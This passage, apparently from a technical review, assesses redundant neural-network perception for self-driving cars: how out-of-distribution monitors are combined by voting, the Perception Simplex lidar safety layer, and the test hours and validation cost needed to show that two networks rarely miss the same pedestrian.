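- A reject class is an extra output for inputs that the network does not recognise.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random values and flags inputs that only a few splits separate from the rest.
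- The local outlier factor flags inputs that lie in a sparser region than their nearest neighbours.

A voter then raises an alarm if one of three monitors does, or only if two do. Suppose each monitor misses 20 percent of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary ones, independently of the others:

| Alarm rule | Unfamiliar inputs missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
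| One monitor alone | 20 | 5 |
| Any one of three | 0.8 | 14.3 |
| At least two of three | 10.4 | 0.7 |

These monitors are unlikely to be independent. In the example design, the reject class is an output of the monitored network, and the other monitors read that network's internal activations. An adversarial input that makes a pedestrian produce activations like those of ordinary road could therefore deceive both the detector and the monitors. Pitale and colleagues regard the monitors as diverse because they use different mathematics, but the paper leaves all experiments and a detailed study of that diversity to future work.

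They also leave adversarial-input detectors out of the voter, arguing that these provide no suitable extra output. That is doubtful for at least one method they cite, the edge-comparison alarm by Klingner and colleagues, which gives a yes-or-no answer that a voter could use directly. As proposed, the design mainly guards against unfamiliar scenes, and its value against attacks is unknown.

### A lidar check beside the network

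*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs the neural network with a conventional algorithm instead of another network, a design also called Synergistic Redundancy. The "mission layer", which runs the open-source driving software Apollo 5.0, drives the car. A separate "safety layer" looks for obstacles with Depth Clustering, which uses the geometry of lidar measurements to separate objects from the ground. Depth Clustering has no learned weights, so engineers can analyse when it will detect an obstacle.

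The safety layer does not classify obstacles, because the car must avoid hitting them whatever they are. In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, a car's perception system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Leaving out classification also simplifies the task, which makes the algorithm easier to analyse.

The safety layer checks whether the mission layer has found each obstacle that the lidar algorithm finds. If the mission layer has missed one, the safety layer calculates whether the obstacle and the car could collide within the time the car needs to stop. It brakes if they could and otherwise leaves the mission layer in control. A missed obstacle in the car's path is the only disagreement that triggers emergency braking, so the two channels are not equal voters.

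For the lidar in their simulation, Bansal and colleagues derive that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x, both in metres, satisfy

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

An obstacle 0.75 metres high, the height they use for the back of a saloon car, is thus certain to be detected within 21.2 metres. After a safety margin of 0.1 metres, the stopping distance D is 21.1 metres. With a maximum deceleration a of 7.5 metres per second squared and a computing delay L of 0.01 seconds, the highest safe speed is

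v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL = 17.7 metres per second

This is about 64 kilometres per hour. In the timing tests, the safety layer's worst-case computing times added up to 0.048 seconds, not 0.01. Using that figure lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on lidar recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset. An automated check counted 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and counted none as missed, attributing 153 to oversized labels and 10 to obstacles that the algorithm had split into several boxes. However, they judged these cases themselves, and many of the labels probably show the same object in successive frames.

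They then ran 2,400 driving simulations with a vehicle in the car's path, using different starting speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, they deleted the obstacle from the mission layer's output. At starting speeds below the limit, these runs ended exactly like those in which the car braked from the first moment. Above the limit, they had more collisions. The safety layer took 7.3 milliseconds on average to find obstacles, compared with 69.4 for the mission layer's segmentation.

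This design could fit the ASIL split that leaves one element at level D and the other without an ASIL. The carmaker would then have to develop the lidar channel to level D but would not have to rely on the neural network for that requirement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* supports a similar idea for software, noting that checks without generative models can differ in kind from the models they check. The split would still require the two layers to be independent, but in the simulation they ran on the same computer.

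The guarantee is also limited to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb into the car's path. The analysis covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later clustering and filtering. By the researchers' attenuation figures, fog cuts the lidar's range from 100 metres in clear air to 1 metre, at which their formula allows a speed of only about 13 kilometres per hour.

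Bansal and colleagues tested no attacks and explicitly excluded lidar spoofing. A flat printed patch should have little effect on an algorithm that measures shape, so the safety layer would probably still detect a pedestrian whom the patch hides from the camera-based detector. The safety layer corrects only missed obstacles, so it would not help if a patch made that detector misread a road sign or report an obstacle that wasn't there.

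### Test hours for a very low joint failure rate

A carmaker without such an analysis might try to prove its claim by testing. Suppose it wants to show that two networks miss the same pedestrian less than once in 100 million hours. This borrows the ASIL D figure for random hardware failures as a yardstick, since ISO 26262 sets no such rate for a network's mistakes. If joint misses occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

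T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ = 300 million hours

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need about 103 years to complete the test. A single joint miss during the test would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours.

Redundancy seems to offer a shortcut, because engineers can test each channel separately and calculate the joint rate. The saving depends almost entirely on what they assume about joint failures. The table treats each hour as one trial and gives the fault-free hours each channel needs:

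| Assumption | Highest allowed failure probability per channel and hour | Fault-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Joint failures are six times as frequent as under independence | 1 in 24,500 | 73,000 |
| 37 percent of each channel's failures are shared | 1 in 37 million | 111 million |

The last two assumptions fit the classifiers of Wen and colleagues equally well at their measured error rate of about 6 percent. At the far lower rates needed here, the two assumptions give test times that differ by a factor of about 1,500. Tests at high error rates cannot show which assumption holds at low ones, and observing enough joint failures to find out would take nearly as long as testing the pair directly.

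Even a small correlation between failures invalidates the calculation. If two channels each fail in one hour out of 10,000 and their failures have a correlation of 0.07, they fail together in about 7 of every million hours, which is 700 times the target. The EMNIST networks still had a correlation of 0.07 after being trained to fail independently.

Even 300 million fault-free hours of testing would not bound the failure rate under attack, because attackers choose the scene. Suppose 10,000 cars with the same detector each pass a crossing with an adversarial patch once a day, and both channels fail on one pass in ten. That would cause 1,000 joint failures a day, whatever rate the tests had established. Mathematical robustness certificates do not depend on how often an attack occurs, but they hold only within stated limits on the attack.

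### Validating each added model

Each added network needs its own training data, development and tests. Reusing the first network's training data costs less but weakens the case that the networks are independent. The networks should share test recordings, because joint failures are visible only when all of them process the same scenes.

Computing time is a manageable part of the burden. At ten frames per second, 30,000 hours of recordings contain about 1.1 billion images. A detector as fast as AdROD's base detector on the Xavier, which runs at 66.9 frames per second, would take 187 days to process them on one Xavier. Using more computers would shorten this proportionally, but each additional network adds the same amount of work.

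The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of networks because independence has to be checked for each pair. Two networks form one pair, three form three and four form six. If the system keeps running after a channel fails, engineers also have to validate the reduced combinations. Counting single networks and the full set, there are three possible combinations with two networks, seven with three and fifteen with four. Retraining one of three networks means repeating its own tests, two pairwise comparisons and the tests of every combination that includes it.

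Labelling is probably a larger expense, since someone has to establish where the pedestrians were. Engineers can reduce this work by checking only the images on which the networks disagree, but this overlooks the pedestrians that every network missed, which is the failure they need to count. Finding those cases requires a reference that does not share the networks' mistakes, such as lidar measurements or human labels for a random sample of all the images.
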